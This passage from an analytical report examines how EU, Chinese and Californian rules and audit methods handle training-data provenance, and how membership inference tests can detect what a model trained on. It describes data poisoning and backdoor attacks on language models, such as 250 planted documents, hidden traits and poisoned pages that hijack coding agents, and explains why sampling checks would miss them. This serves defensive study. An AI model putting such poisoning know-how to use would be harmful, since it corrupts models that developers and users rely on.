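The amendments also spell out a second way to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products. If a high-risk system falls under that law and meets its requirements, authorities will treat it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements too, so far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration that covered passwords and software updates but not poisoning presumably wouldn't be enough. Davenport warns standards writers that some systems fall under the AI Act but not the Cyber Resilience Act, so his committee can't simply rely on Cyber Resilience Act standards.

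### The public summary for general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new one on the EU market has had to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to do so. The summary is mainly meant to help people with a legitimate interest, especially copyright holders, exercise their rights.

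The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. It asks for:

- the provider, the model and any earlier model on which it is based
- the types of data, with the size of each in broad ranges
- the large public datasets used, by name, and a general description of private ones
- for scraped data, the crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content
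- whether the provider trained on users' data or on synthetic data, and which models generated the latter
- how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content

Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 of them, whichever is fewer.

The summaries are partly useful for security. If someone finds poisoned data in a popular public dataset, the summaries show which models probably trained on it. The entry on synthetic data, which EN 304 223 does not require, could help trace a hidden trait back to the model that passed it on.

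For most attacks, though, the summary is far too coarse. If the developer's crawler visited ten million domains, the summary would list only the largest million, which would probably not include a site as small as the home-repair site that carried malicious text from 3 to 17 March. Even if the site were listed, the summary would give the period of the whole crawl, not the time of each visit. It has no hashes, so nobody could tell a clean copy from a malicious one, and it doesn't show which pages passed the developer's filters. If an attacker spread 250 documents over obscure or expired domains, the summary would omit almost all of those domains.

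Asking for more detail might not fix this. A complete public list of addresses and retrieval times would let outsiders look up a reported attack, but it would also show attackers which sites a developer reads and how often it returns. Attackers could use that information to time a malicious edit, much as they could with Wikipedia's predictable copying schedule. Developers would also object that the list revealed trade secrets. A security record therefore needs to be more detailed than a public summary and available to fewer people.

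The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on the type and provenance of their data, how they curated it and how they checked for unsuitable sources. They must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Free and open-source models are exempt unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk. It is unclear how detailed the documentation must be, and no harmonised standard is being developed to clarify it. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission points providers to a voluntary code of practice, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

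## China's sampling tests for training data

China's cybersecurity standards for generative AI set numerical thresholds for how much unlawful content a source may contain, how many items a developer has to check, and what share of them has to pass. EU law instead leaves providers to work out how much data is "sufficiently representative".

### The three documents

TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the 2024 version of these limits in *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), usually called TC260-003. Generative AI providers that must file with the authorities assess themselves against the document, or hire an outside body to do so, and submit the report with their filing.

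In April 2025 China's market regulator, SAMR, and its standardisation agency issued two national standards, which took effect on 1 November 2025. SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, 2025) covers datasets. SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (GB/T 45654, 2025) covers whole services and builds on TC260-003. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it.

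According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, China has both mandatory and recommended national standards. The "T" in "GB/T" marks these two standards as recommended. But GB/T 45654 is meant to support the filing process, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the authorities may take down public AI services that haven't completed a required filing. A chatbot company in China therefore has a stronger reason to follow GB/T 45654 than most European developers have to follow EN 304 223.

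CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of GB/T 45654 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). In a note, the translator doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. The translator also explains that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and that the translation mostly uses "safety" because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than sabotage. This helps to explain why a cybersecurity committee wrote tests that largely ignore attackers.

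### Records for each kind of source

GB/T 45654 sets different duties for four kinds of data. An annex suggests how to check each one:

| Kind of data | What the developer must have | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | Compliance with the licence, or separate authorisation | At least 10% of the datasets |
| Data the developer collected or made | Collection records, and nothing that others have clearly barred from collection | At least 1,000 items for a timestamp and source, and 100 of those for barred material |
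| Purchased data | A valid contract, and the seller's commitments and evidence on source, quality and safety | At least 10% of the transaction records |
| Users' input | A record of each user's authorisation | At least 10% of the data, or 1,000 items |

A developer must not use purchased data if the seller can't provide the commitments and evidence. The developer must also review whatever the seller provides, but the standard doesn't specify what an adequate review involves.

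A note to the rule on open data covers lists of web addresses, such as COYO-700M. A developer that trains on the linked pictures must treat them as data it collected itself, so it needs its own collection records. This requirement is sensible, given the risk from expired domains.

GB/T 45652 requires each sample from the web to carry its own address or that of the page it came from, which EN 304 223 only recommends. A developer who heard about the malicious text on the home-repair site could find every sample from that page. But GB/T 45652 doesn't require a retrieval time or a hash for web pages, so the developer might still not know which version it had. The timestamp in the table comes from an annex that is for reference only.

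The same standard requires developers to keep training data in separate, labelled batches to make it traceable. For fine-tuning data that another AI service generated, they must record the provider, the version, the time and an identifier. This goes further than EN 304 223, although the record might not reveal the base model.

Data of the same type, such as text in one language, has to come from several sources, each supplying at least 1% of it. Taken literally, this allows at most 100 sources for English text, and no broad web crawl could comply, because GB/T 45654 counts a single domain name as a source. SAMR probably meant the 1% minimum to apply to each *kind* of source, such as websites, other organisations and users, and the wording of the evaluation method allows that reading.

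### The limits and pass rates

| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45652 (2025) | GB/T 45654 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a source if unlawful or "unhealthy" content exceeds | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Items that people check | At least 4,000 in total | At least 4,000 in total | At least 4,000 for each type, such as text or images |
| Share that must pass | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Items that software checks | At least 10% of the total | At least 10% of the total | At least 10% of each type |
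| Share that must pass | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Where the sampling figures appear | Requirements | Evaluation methods in the main text | Annex for reference |

The automated check, which uses keywords or classifiers (models that sort items into categories), requires a 98% pass rate, while the 4,000 items that people read need only 96%. None of the documents explains the difference. One possible reason is that software misses more bad items than human readers do. If it detects only half of them, a dataset in which 4% of items are bad will appear to have 2%.

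Developers apply the 5% limit twice, once before collecting from a source and again afterwards. Neither national standard specifies how many items to sample from each source, though the result depends heavily on that number. For example, if 10% of a website's pages are unlawful, twice the limit, a developer who samples 20 pages has a 39% chance of finding at most one unlawful page. The site would then pass, because one page in 20 is exactly 5%, which doesn't exceed the limit.

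The developer has to filter all the data between collection and training. GB/T 45652 then sets a stricter check than the ones in the table: the assessor takes at least 1,000 filtered items, and none may contain unlawful content unless the developer has recorded it and kept it out of training. A dataset with 1% bad items would easily pass the 96% test, but a random sample of 1,000 items from it would contain no bad ones only about once in 23,000 tries. The standard doesn't explain why it allows 4% bad items in one test and none in the other.

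### What makes an item fail

An item fails if it contains any of 31 risks, which TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 list in almost identical words. They fall into five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values"
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial offences, such as copyright infringement and leaking trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation
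- two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful content, for services with high safety needs, such as medical information

The 5% limit on sources covers only the first 29 risks. The first group includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which developers in many countries also filter out. It also includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism and harm to the national image. CSET's translation of the draft of GB/T 45652, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), includes a note that the draft's definition of safety extends to censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that shows China in an unflattering light.

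An accurate news report could therefore fail, while a page with the wrong boiling point for alcohol would usually pass. GB/T 45652 does require developers to assess whether their data is truthful, but it sets no pass rate for this. Under GB/T 45654, developers have to relabel a batch of labelled data if a spot check finds inaccurate labels, but they have to discard the batch if the check finds unlawful content.

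The rules for the automated check show similar priorities. The annex to GB/T 45654 calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. It sets no minimum number of keywords for copyright, privacy or inaccuracy. Developers who use foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must also add a "reasonable" share of domestic data.

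ISO/IEC defines data quality by the organisation's own requirements, and in China the state has supplied many of them. Every pass rate depends on a decision about what counts as bad data, and the Chinese standards publish theirs. A Western developer who reports that 98% of its data passed a "quality filter" has also made such a decision, often without publishing it. The Chinese choice is open to dispute within China too. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials hesitate to regulate too much.

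### Finding 250 documents among 100 million

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 of a developer's 100 million documents. In the 2025 experiment, 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish. The share of bad documents, *p*, is then 0.00025%.

A document picked at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the developer picks *n* documents, all of them are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance of picking at least one bad document is

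P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The people checking a sample of 4,000 would have about a 1% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

To find the sample needed for a 95% chance, set P to 0.95 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p* ≈ 1.2 million

At 30 seconds per document, one person would need about 33 hours to read 4,000 documents and 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, to read 1.2 million. A developer could pay for the larger review, but it would cover 300 times as many documents as the standards call for.

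The automated check uses a much larger sample. Ten per cent of this dataset is 10 million documents, which would include about 25 of the 250 poisoned ones on average, so the chance of missing all of them is negligible.

The person or program checking the sample also has to recognise the document as bad. If a checker recognises a fraction *r* of the poisoned documents, *p* in the formula becomes *p* × *r*. A checker that recognises one in ten would need to read 12 million documents for the same 95% chance, and one that recognises none would fail however large the sample.

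For these tests, *r* may well be close to zero. A reader would probably notice a document that breaks off into gibberish. But for an ordinary chatbot, gibberish falls under none of the 31 risks, so the reader would be right to pass it. The keyword list wouldn't catch it either. Lists of numbers that carry a hidden trait would pass for the same reason. A page that states a false rule about file paths, like the poison that hijacked coding agents, might count as "false and harmful information", but only if the reader knew that the rule was false and what the page was for.

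The dataset would pass even if every poisoned document were recognized. A 98% pass rate allows 2 million bad documents among 100 million, and the attacker needs only 250. The automated sample would include 25 of those, but it could contain 200,000 bad documents and still pass. The developer might remove the 25 and look for more like them, which would be far more useful than the score, but the pass rate gives no reason to do so.

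### What a pass can certify

A sample of 4,000 items is large enough to measure how common a problem is. A dataset with 3% bad items will almost always pass the 96% test, and one with 5% will almost always fail. If the checkers apply the list consistently, a pass is therefore good evidence that not much more than 4% of the data is unlawful under Chinese rules. This is useful for content such as abusive language, which affects a model through its quantity.

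The same sample can't show that a rare item is absent. Even if all 4,000 items are clean, a much better result than the standards ask for, the developer can be 95% confident only that the bad share is below about 3/4,000, or 0.075%, by the formula above. A dataset of 100 million documents could still contain up to about 75,000 bad ones.

Sampling works better on fine-tuning data because those datasets are smaller. If 250 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. GB/T 45652 is also stricter about fine-tuning data, and calls for a sample of at least 10% or 1,000 items from the filtered data, with no known risk content. This would be a reasonable test for poisoning, but the standard doesn't count poisoned examples as risk content.

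GB/T 45652 describes two kinds of data poisoning. One adds many wrong labels or irrelevant items to make a model worse in general, and the other plants items with a particular feature to cause errors on chosen inputs. The standard only recommends that developers look for such data and repair or remove it. The matching item in the evaluation is optional, so a developer can skip the search and still conform.

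GB/T 45654 requires developers to test their models for backdoors regularly but doesn't specify a method or a pass rate. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that SAMR has named model "poisoning" as a common risk and that China has worked with other countries on a guideline on generative AI risks, so more guidance may follow. A numerical limit on poisoned items would be of little use in such a guideline without a method for recognising them.

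## How an auditor checks the records

Developers write most of the records that these standards and laws call for, so someone else needs to check that the records are true. Suppose a city council wants to buy the road-sign company's model. The company claims to meet the provision in ETSI EN 304 223 that requires developers to document how they obtained public training data and where it came from. The council hires an assessor to check this one claim.

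### Four levels of checking

The assessor starts with a document check, asking the company for its written account of how the data was collected. The company sends two pages stating that a crawler collected two million photographs from driving blogs and photo-sharing sites between January and March. This check takes ten minutes and confirms only that the document exists.

A process check takes a few days. The assessor reads the company's procedure for crawls, interviews the engineers who run them and asks for each crawl's log. The assessor learns that the February log is missing because a contractor ran that crawl on its own computer. This is useful to know because the same thing could easily happen again, but the existing logs could still be wrong.

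For a sample check, the assessor compares the records with the stored data. They pick 300 photographs at random, recompute each one's hash and compare it with the hash in the photograph's entry. If 1% of the photographs have a missing or wrong entry, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. This check can reveal unrecorded photographs but not deleted ones, so the assessor also picks 300 entries and looks for the matching photographs. The company should hand over a hash of the whole collection and its records before it learns which items the assessor will pick. Otherwise, its staff could correct just those entries.

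A matching hash doesn't confirm the address in the entry, because an engineer could have attached the wrong address to an unchanged file. For web pages, the auditor can look for the same address in Common Crawl, which keeps its own dated copies. This works for only some entries, since few pages have a copy from the right day.

The hardest is a training check, which tests whether the company trained the model on the data it has in storage. Suppose it trained on version 3 of the photographs, later found doctored stop signs in some of them, deleted the doctored images and showed the assessor version 3.1. Every sampled entry would match. The training logs may name the version, but the company also wrote the logs. Better evidence must come from the model itself or from cryptographic records of the training run.

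Process and sample checks are good at catching carelessness but much worse at catching deliberate deception. They are still worth doing because carelessness seems common, judging by the licence records that Longpre and colleagues audited.

### Certificates and test specifications

Many buyers would accept a certificate instead of hiring an assessor. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how organisations manage their AI work, and certification bodies audit companies against it. One of its controls calls for a documented process for recording data provenance. An auditor would therefore do a document check and a process check, and might look at a few records to see whether staff follow the process.

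But certifying a company doesn't certify its systems, as Bezombes and colleagues' review for ENISA implies. One reason is that the company largely decides how detailed its process is. If the road-sign company's procedure tells engineers to record only the type of website, and they always do, an auditor could find no fault with the process even though nobody has recorded any addresses. The auditor also checks only some of the company's projects, which may not include the model the council wants.

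A set of tests for EN 304 223 itself would be more direct. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described ETSI's specification for this, TS 104 216, as still in development. For traceability, a lot depends on how such a specification words the test for public data. The two pages about driving blogs will probably pass if the assessor only has to check that a document names the sources, but they will fail if the assessor has to pick 50 photographs and ask for the address and retrieval time of each. However, ETSI only recommends recording addresses and times, so a conformance test can't fairly require them.

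Another ETSI report, TR 103 910, covers how to test systems built with machine learning. Tests of a system's behaviour can measure, for example, how often the model misreads a sign in fog. They don't show which website a photograph came from, so the council needs records of the data's sources as well as test results.

### Continuous auditing

One-off audits can't keep up with a company that retrains every night. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), numbered TS 104 008, sets out a method that replaces the occasional audit with a cycle of automatic measurements. The table applies it to the claim about public data, with invented figures:

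| Step | What happens in general | What happens at the road-sign company |
|---|---|---|
| A0: scoping | The company lists the standards, laws and other rules it has to meet | The list includes the provision on public data |
| A1: operationalisation | The company turns each rule into something that software can measure, with a threshold | All new web photographs need an address, a time and a matching hash |
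| A2: measurement | Software collects the evidence | A script checks the 9,000 photographs that arrived today |
| A3: analysis | Software compares the results with the thresholds | 412 photographs have no address |
| A4: reporting | Software updates the system's conformity status and produces a report | The status changes to "does not conform" |
| A5: follow-up | The company corrects the fault, and the next cycle tests the correction | Engineers repair the crawler, and tomorrow's photographs pass |

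Steps A2 to A5 then repeat on a schedule, after an update, or in response to an event such as a security alert. Stakeholders, such as customers or regulators, approve the measurement plan at the start and again whenever the system, its data or the rules change significantly. They also review the regular reports.

This suits training data fairly well because software could recompute the hashes of all two million photographs in a few hours. The auditor would not need to rely on a sample of 300. The company can use the results for its own assessment, pass them to an outside assessor or use them to support certification. ETSI describes a "living certificate", which a certification body's software could renew or withdraw as new evidence arrives.

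However, the company being audited writes the measurement plan, runs the software and supplies the evidence. If the plan measures only whether a document about sources exists, the software will check for that document every night and the company will pass every time. Continuous auditing makes checks more frequent, but their depth depends on the plan, so the council should read the plan before the reports. The AI Act doesn't require continuous auditing, so the council can't count on suppliers using it, although ETSI expects future harmonised standards to call for continuous assessment.

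### What outsiders can see

Assessors can check only what a developer shows them. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, divide disclosure into two broad levels, documentation and access, with five steps:

| Level | What the developer discloses | What the council could learn about a doctored photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | Size, types of source, processing, whether there is personal or copyrighted material | Whether the company used web photographs at all |
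| 1b: supply chain information | How and when it collected the data, licences, vendors, contracts, the people who labelled it | Whether a crawl took place during the attack |
| 2a: membership access | A yes or no for one item | Whether this photograph is in the dataset |
| 2b: subset access | Part of the data, such as a sample | Probably nothing, unless the sample happens to include it |
| 2c: full access | All the data for at least one stage of training or testing | Whether this photograph and any similar ones are there |

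A document check needs only the first level of access. A sample check needs access to at least a subset of the data, and the assessor must choose the sample. Even full access isn't enough for a training check, because the company could hand over a different dataset from the one it trained on.

Shen and colleagues split the problem of verifying access into two questions. The first is whether the developer trained on everything it disclosed, which an assessor can test by checking whether the model predicts the disclosed items better than similar items it was not trained on. The second is whether the developer left any training data out of the disclosure. This is much harder to test, because the assessor has to guess what is missing first. That is a serious weakness for security, since a company that wanted to hide poisoned data would leave it out.

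### California's disclosure law in practice

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It covers systems released to Californians since January 2022, with exceptions for certain security, aviation and defence systems. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain personal information, when the developer collected and first used them, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The summary doesn't have to include page addresses or hashes.

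Shen and colleagues use AB 2013 to illustrate three gaps in transparency policy. One of these, the specification gap, lies between a law's goals and the disclosures it requires. Legislators wanted to protect consumers, but after industry objections they reduced "a description" of the datasets to a high-level summary and allowed ranges for the number of data points. Readers can learn from a summary that a dataset contains personal information, but not whether it includes their own. To find that out, they need membership access, which no current policy requires. Shen and colleagues didn't examine security as a goal, but the same reasoning applies. To learn whether a model was trained on a doctored photograph, the council needs an answer about that photograph, preferably with a hash or retrieval time.

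The enforcement gap lies between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues compare data disclosures with American food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it later gave up random sampling. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and has no provision for audits. The likely route is California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Penalties under the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A full disclosure can also expose a developer to copyright or privacy lawsuits, so a vague one may be the cheaper risk. The state's Justice Department has since requested money to monitor and enforce the law, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

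The impact gap arises when disclosure doesn't change behaviour. Readers may not understand the information or may have no better product to switch to, and companies can comply while revealing little. After the US required labels to name sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it, because companies risk little by reporting too much. Similarly, Google's disclosure under AB 2013 covers services from advertising to YouTube with one short statement that datasets "may include" copyrighted material. That will almost always be true, so readers can't use it to tell one dataset from another.

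OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published summaries. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's the most detailed, with some information on how it acquires and processes data, but considered none specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data or copyright. OpenAI groups its sources into broad types, such as public data, partners' data, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data. A researcher who reported the malicious home-repair page would learn almost nothing from these categories. xAI, which makes the Grok models, posted a limited summary as a precaution while suing to block the law.

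AB 2013 calls for the shallowest kind of check. The other schemes go somewhat further, but none calls for a training check:

| Scheme | Deepest check it calls for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | A summary exists | No named agency |
| EU summary for general-purpose models | A summary exists in the set format | The European Commission |
| EN 304 223 | A document exists, with anything further left to the assessor | The developer or an assessor |
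| ISO/IEC 42001 | Staff follow the process | A certification body |
| GB/T 45654, in an annex for reference | At least 1,000 sampled items have a source and a timestamp | The developer or an outside body it hires |
| TS 104 008 | Entries match the stored data, if the developer's plan measures this | The developer, sometimes with an outside assessor |

### The dispute over secrecy

xAI sued California before the law took effect, and set out its objections in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It argues that its data sources, the sizes of its datasets and its cleaning methods are trade secrets, so that forcing it to publish them takes its property without compensation. It gives the example of legal data. Many developers would think of the courts' own websites, while one that also uses less obvious sources could train a better model. If its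 rivals learned of those sources, they could collect the same data. xAI also argues that the law violates its freedom of speech and is too vague, and that consumers care about how a model performs, not about its datasets.

The trade-secret argument is fairly convincing for a list of unusual sources, but less so for a broad description such as "public internet data", which most rivals could guess. The argument about performance doesn't hold for security, because a model with a backdoor can still perform well on tests.

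On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to stop California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he saw a "distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that xAI would win on free speech, and he left room for the company to show later that high-level summaries are of limited use to consumers.

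xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, heard arguments on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The original case is on hold in the meantime, and the law remains in force.

California argues that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. But the more general the summaries are, the harder it is to show that they help anyone choose a model. The constitutional question may partly depend on this same specification gap.

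Developers have other reasons to keep training data secret. It often contains personal information, which publishing the data would spread further. Publishing it could also help attackers choose their targets, as could a more detailed EU summary.

Critics reply that secrecy leaves the public with statements nobody has checked. If the council reads that a supplier has "documented its sources", it may skip tests it would otherwise have run and end up worse off than with no statement. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page on the free-speech organisation's brief in support of the law, argues that technology companies control what outsiders can learn about their systems and that disclosure laws can weaken this control. However, the brief defends a duty to publish, which doesn't by itself ensure that the published statements are true.

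There are good arguments both for disclosing training data and for keeping it secret, but the arguments for secrecy mostly concern public disclosure. They are much weaker against showing the data to an auditor who has promised to keep it confidential.

### Confidential access

A judge has already arranged such access in a copyright case that authors brought against OpenAI. The protocol the judge adopted let the plaintiffs' representatives inspect training data in a secure room, on a computer with no network connection, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Futurism reported that the room was at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and that this was the first time the company had let outsiders view its training data.

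The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over one entire dataset, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). OpenAI had objected that this would be burdensome and would put the data on a less secure system. The court kept details such as the dataset's size secret and told the parties to agree on stronger security. xAI correctly cites an order from the same case as evidence that training data deserves protection, but the case also shows that a court can protect data and still let the other side examine it.

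An assessor in a secure room could carry out a full sample check on the road-sign company's photographs, but would also need the records and software to compute hashes. Searching for text is less reliable. Shen and colleagues warn that a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations, so an attacker's reworded copies could go unnoticed.

The council can't see the data, so it would have to trust the assessor's report. The report should state which of the four checks the assessor carried out, how many items they sampled and who chose those items. A sentence such as "we reviewed the company's data documentation" doesn't show whether the review took ten minutes or a month.

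### Answers about single items

The developer could also answer questions about individual items. A researcher who discovers a malicious page could submit its address or hash, and the developer would reply whether the page was in the training data and, ideally, when the crawler fetched it. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, and it reveals much less than a list of sources.

The service would still need limits, because a rival could submit a million addresses and reconstruct much of the list, and an attacker could check whether a planted document had got through the filters. The developer could restrict access to approved researchers, cap the number of queries and log each user's queries. It would also have to decide what counts as a match, since a hash finds only exact copies, while a looser search may match harmless pages that share a common phrase.

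The developer's answers can be wrong or dishonest. It can prove a "yes" by producing the item, or with a short proof from a Merkle tree if it has published the root. A "no" is harder to prove, and a developer with a poisoned model would want to answer "no". An auditor with confidential access could check some of the "no" answers against the stored data, but would still depend on the developer to provide the data it actually trained on.

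## Testing a finished model for what it was trained on

An outsider who can't trust the developer's records may still be able to test the model itself. A model usually predicts text slightly better after training on it, and most tests try to detect this improvement from the probability the model gives to each token. Anyone can compute these probabilities if the developer has published the model's parameters, but users of a commercial chatbot may not be able to see the probabilities.

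### Membership inference step by step

Membership inference began as a privacy attack. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested it on hospital records, where being in the dataset can reveal something about a patient. An auditor can use the same method to check a developer's claims about training data.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a developer trained a language model on the malicious version of the home-repair page. (The figures are invented.)

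1. The researcher computes the model's loss on the page, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token. The average is 2.10.
2. A low loss may only mean that the page is easy to predict. The researcher therefore computes the loss under reference models, which are similar models trained without the page. Their average is 2.16, so the tested model does better by 0.06.
3. The researcher measures the same difference for pages that were certainly not in the training data. Only 1% of them exceed 0.05, so the researcher sets the threshold there and flags the malicious page as a probable member of the training set.

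The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest membership inference attacks, uses many reference models. In the attack's full form, the tester trains some of these models with the item and some without it, then calculates which group the tested model resembles more.

A test's true positive rate is the share of members that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Even when the false positive rate is low, most flagged pages can be false alarms if few of the tested pages were in the training data. Suppose a test flags 40% of members and 1% of non-members, and a researcher runs it on 10,000 pages, of which 20 were in the training data. It flags 8 of the 20 and about 100 of the other 9,980, so about 93% of the flagged pages are false alarms. If 5,000 of the pages had been members, the same test would have flagged 2,000 correctly and 50 wrongly.

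In general, if a share π of the tested items are members, the share of flagged items that really are members (the precision) is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, used this formula to re-examine LiRA on smaller models, mostly image classifiers, with 256 reference models. They trained the classifiers with standard measures against overfitting and set the threshold without access to the tested model's data. On a common set of small photographs, they aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% but got 0.033% on average. Precision was 91% when one item in ten was a member and 67% when one in a hundred was.

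They also tested traffic-sign classifiers. When these started from a model pretrained on general images, as the road-sign company's classifier might, the best variant of the test flagged 0.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is little better than guessing.

### Results on large language models

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues pretrained more than 4,000 models to measure how well LiRA works on language models with up to a billion parameters (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). Under typical training conditions, its AUC stayed below 0.7. Larger models weren't consistently easier to test, but LiRA worked better when a model was trained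 repeatedly on the same data. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They paired documents of similar type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's training, replacing 0.135% of the text with the chosen documents. The developer's released model served as a near-perfect reference because it was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the substitutions. An outsider testing a real model would not have such a reference.

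Even so, the test rarely identified a document that had appeared only once in the training data. The AUC was 0.767. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test flagged 3.8% of members (documents in the training data), or 8.8% after an adjustment for noise in each document's score. At the 3.8% detection rate, if 0.2% of the tested documents were members, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged documents would be members. Short, formulaic texts were easier to identify. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the unadjusted test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers.

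The test caught 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. Each of the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs, however. An attacker who pastes the same text onto many pages therefore probably leaves a much clearer trace than one who rewords every copy.

The trace also remains after the training that turns a model into an assistant. When Banaei and colleagues put both models through the developer's full process for this training, 89% of the average effect persisted.

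Results are worse without a good reference model. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the best average AUC was 0.68. One of the two methods that reached this score is among the simplest. It compares the model's loss on a text with how far ordinary compression software can shrink that text. Scores improved up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off, so there is little reason to expect the largest commercial models to be easy to test.

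### Why earlier results looked better

Several earlier papers reported much higher success, but many had compared members and non-members that differed in other ways. WikiMIA, a popular test set, took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built a classifier that counted words and never used the language model. It identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Similarly simple methods beat the published attacks on all eight datasets they examined.

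Dates are hard to match closely enough. Das and colleagues found that scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label from a conference with a March deadline. GPT-4 came out that March.

Differences in topic can mislead an auditor just as badly. In the OLMo experiment, training the model on some scientific papers also made it better at predicting papers it was not trained on. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 of these papers with Stack Exchange posts that were also not in the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers would not have fixed this, because they all shared the same bias.

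One safeguard is to repeat the comparison on a second model that certainly didn't train on the data, as *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does. Only accuracy above what the comparison achieves on the second model counts as evidence.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag items that were not in the training data but closely resemble items that were. The clean and malicious versions of the home-repair page may differ by one paragraph, so a test could easily flag the malicious version when the developer had trained only on the clean one.

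### Dataset inference

Dataset inference tests whether a developer used a whole collection to train a model. It compares the model's performance on the collection with its performance on similar items that the developer never had. Each item gives only a weak signal, but random differences tend to cancel out across many items.

Banaei and colleagues calculated how many pairs of documents they would need for an 80% chance of detecting the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

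| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 at best | Not reported |
| The same model before the last stage of training | 0.60 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.75 | 14 |
| The near-perfect reference | 0.77 | 13 |

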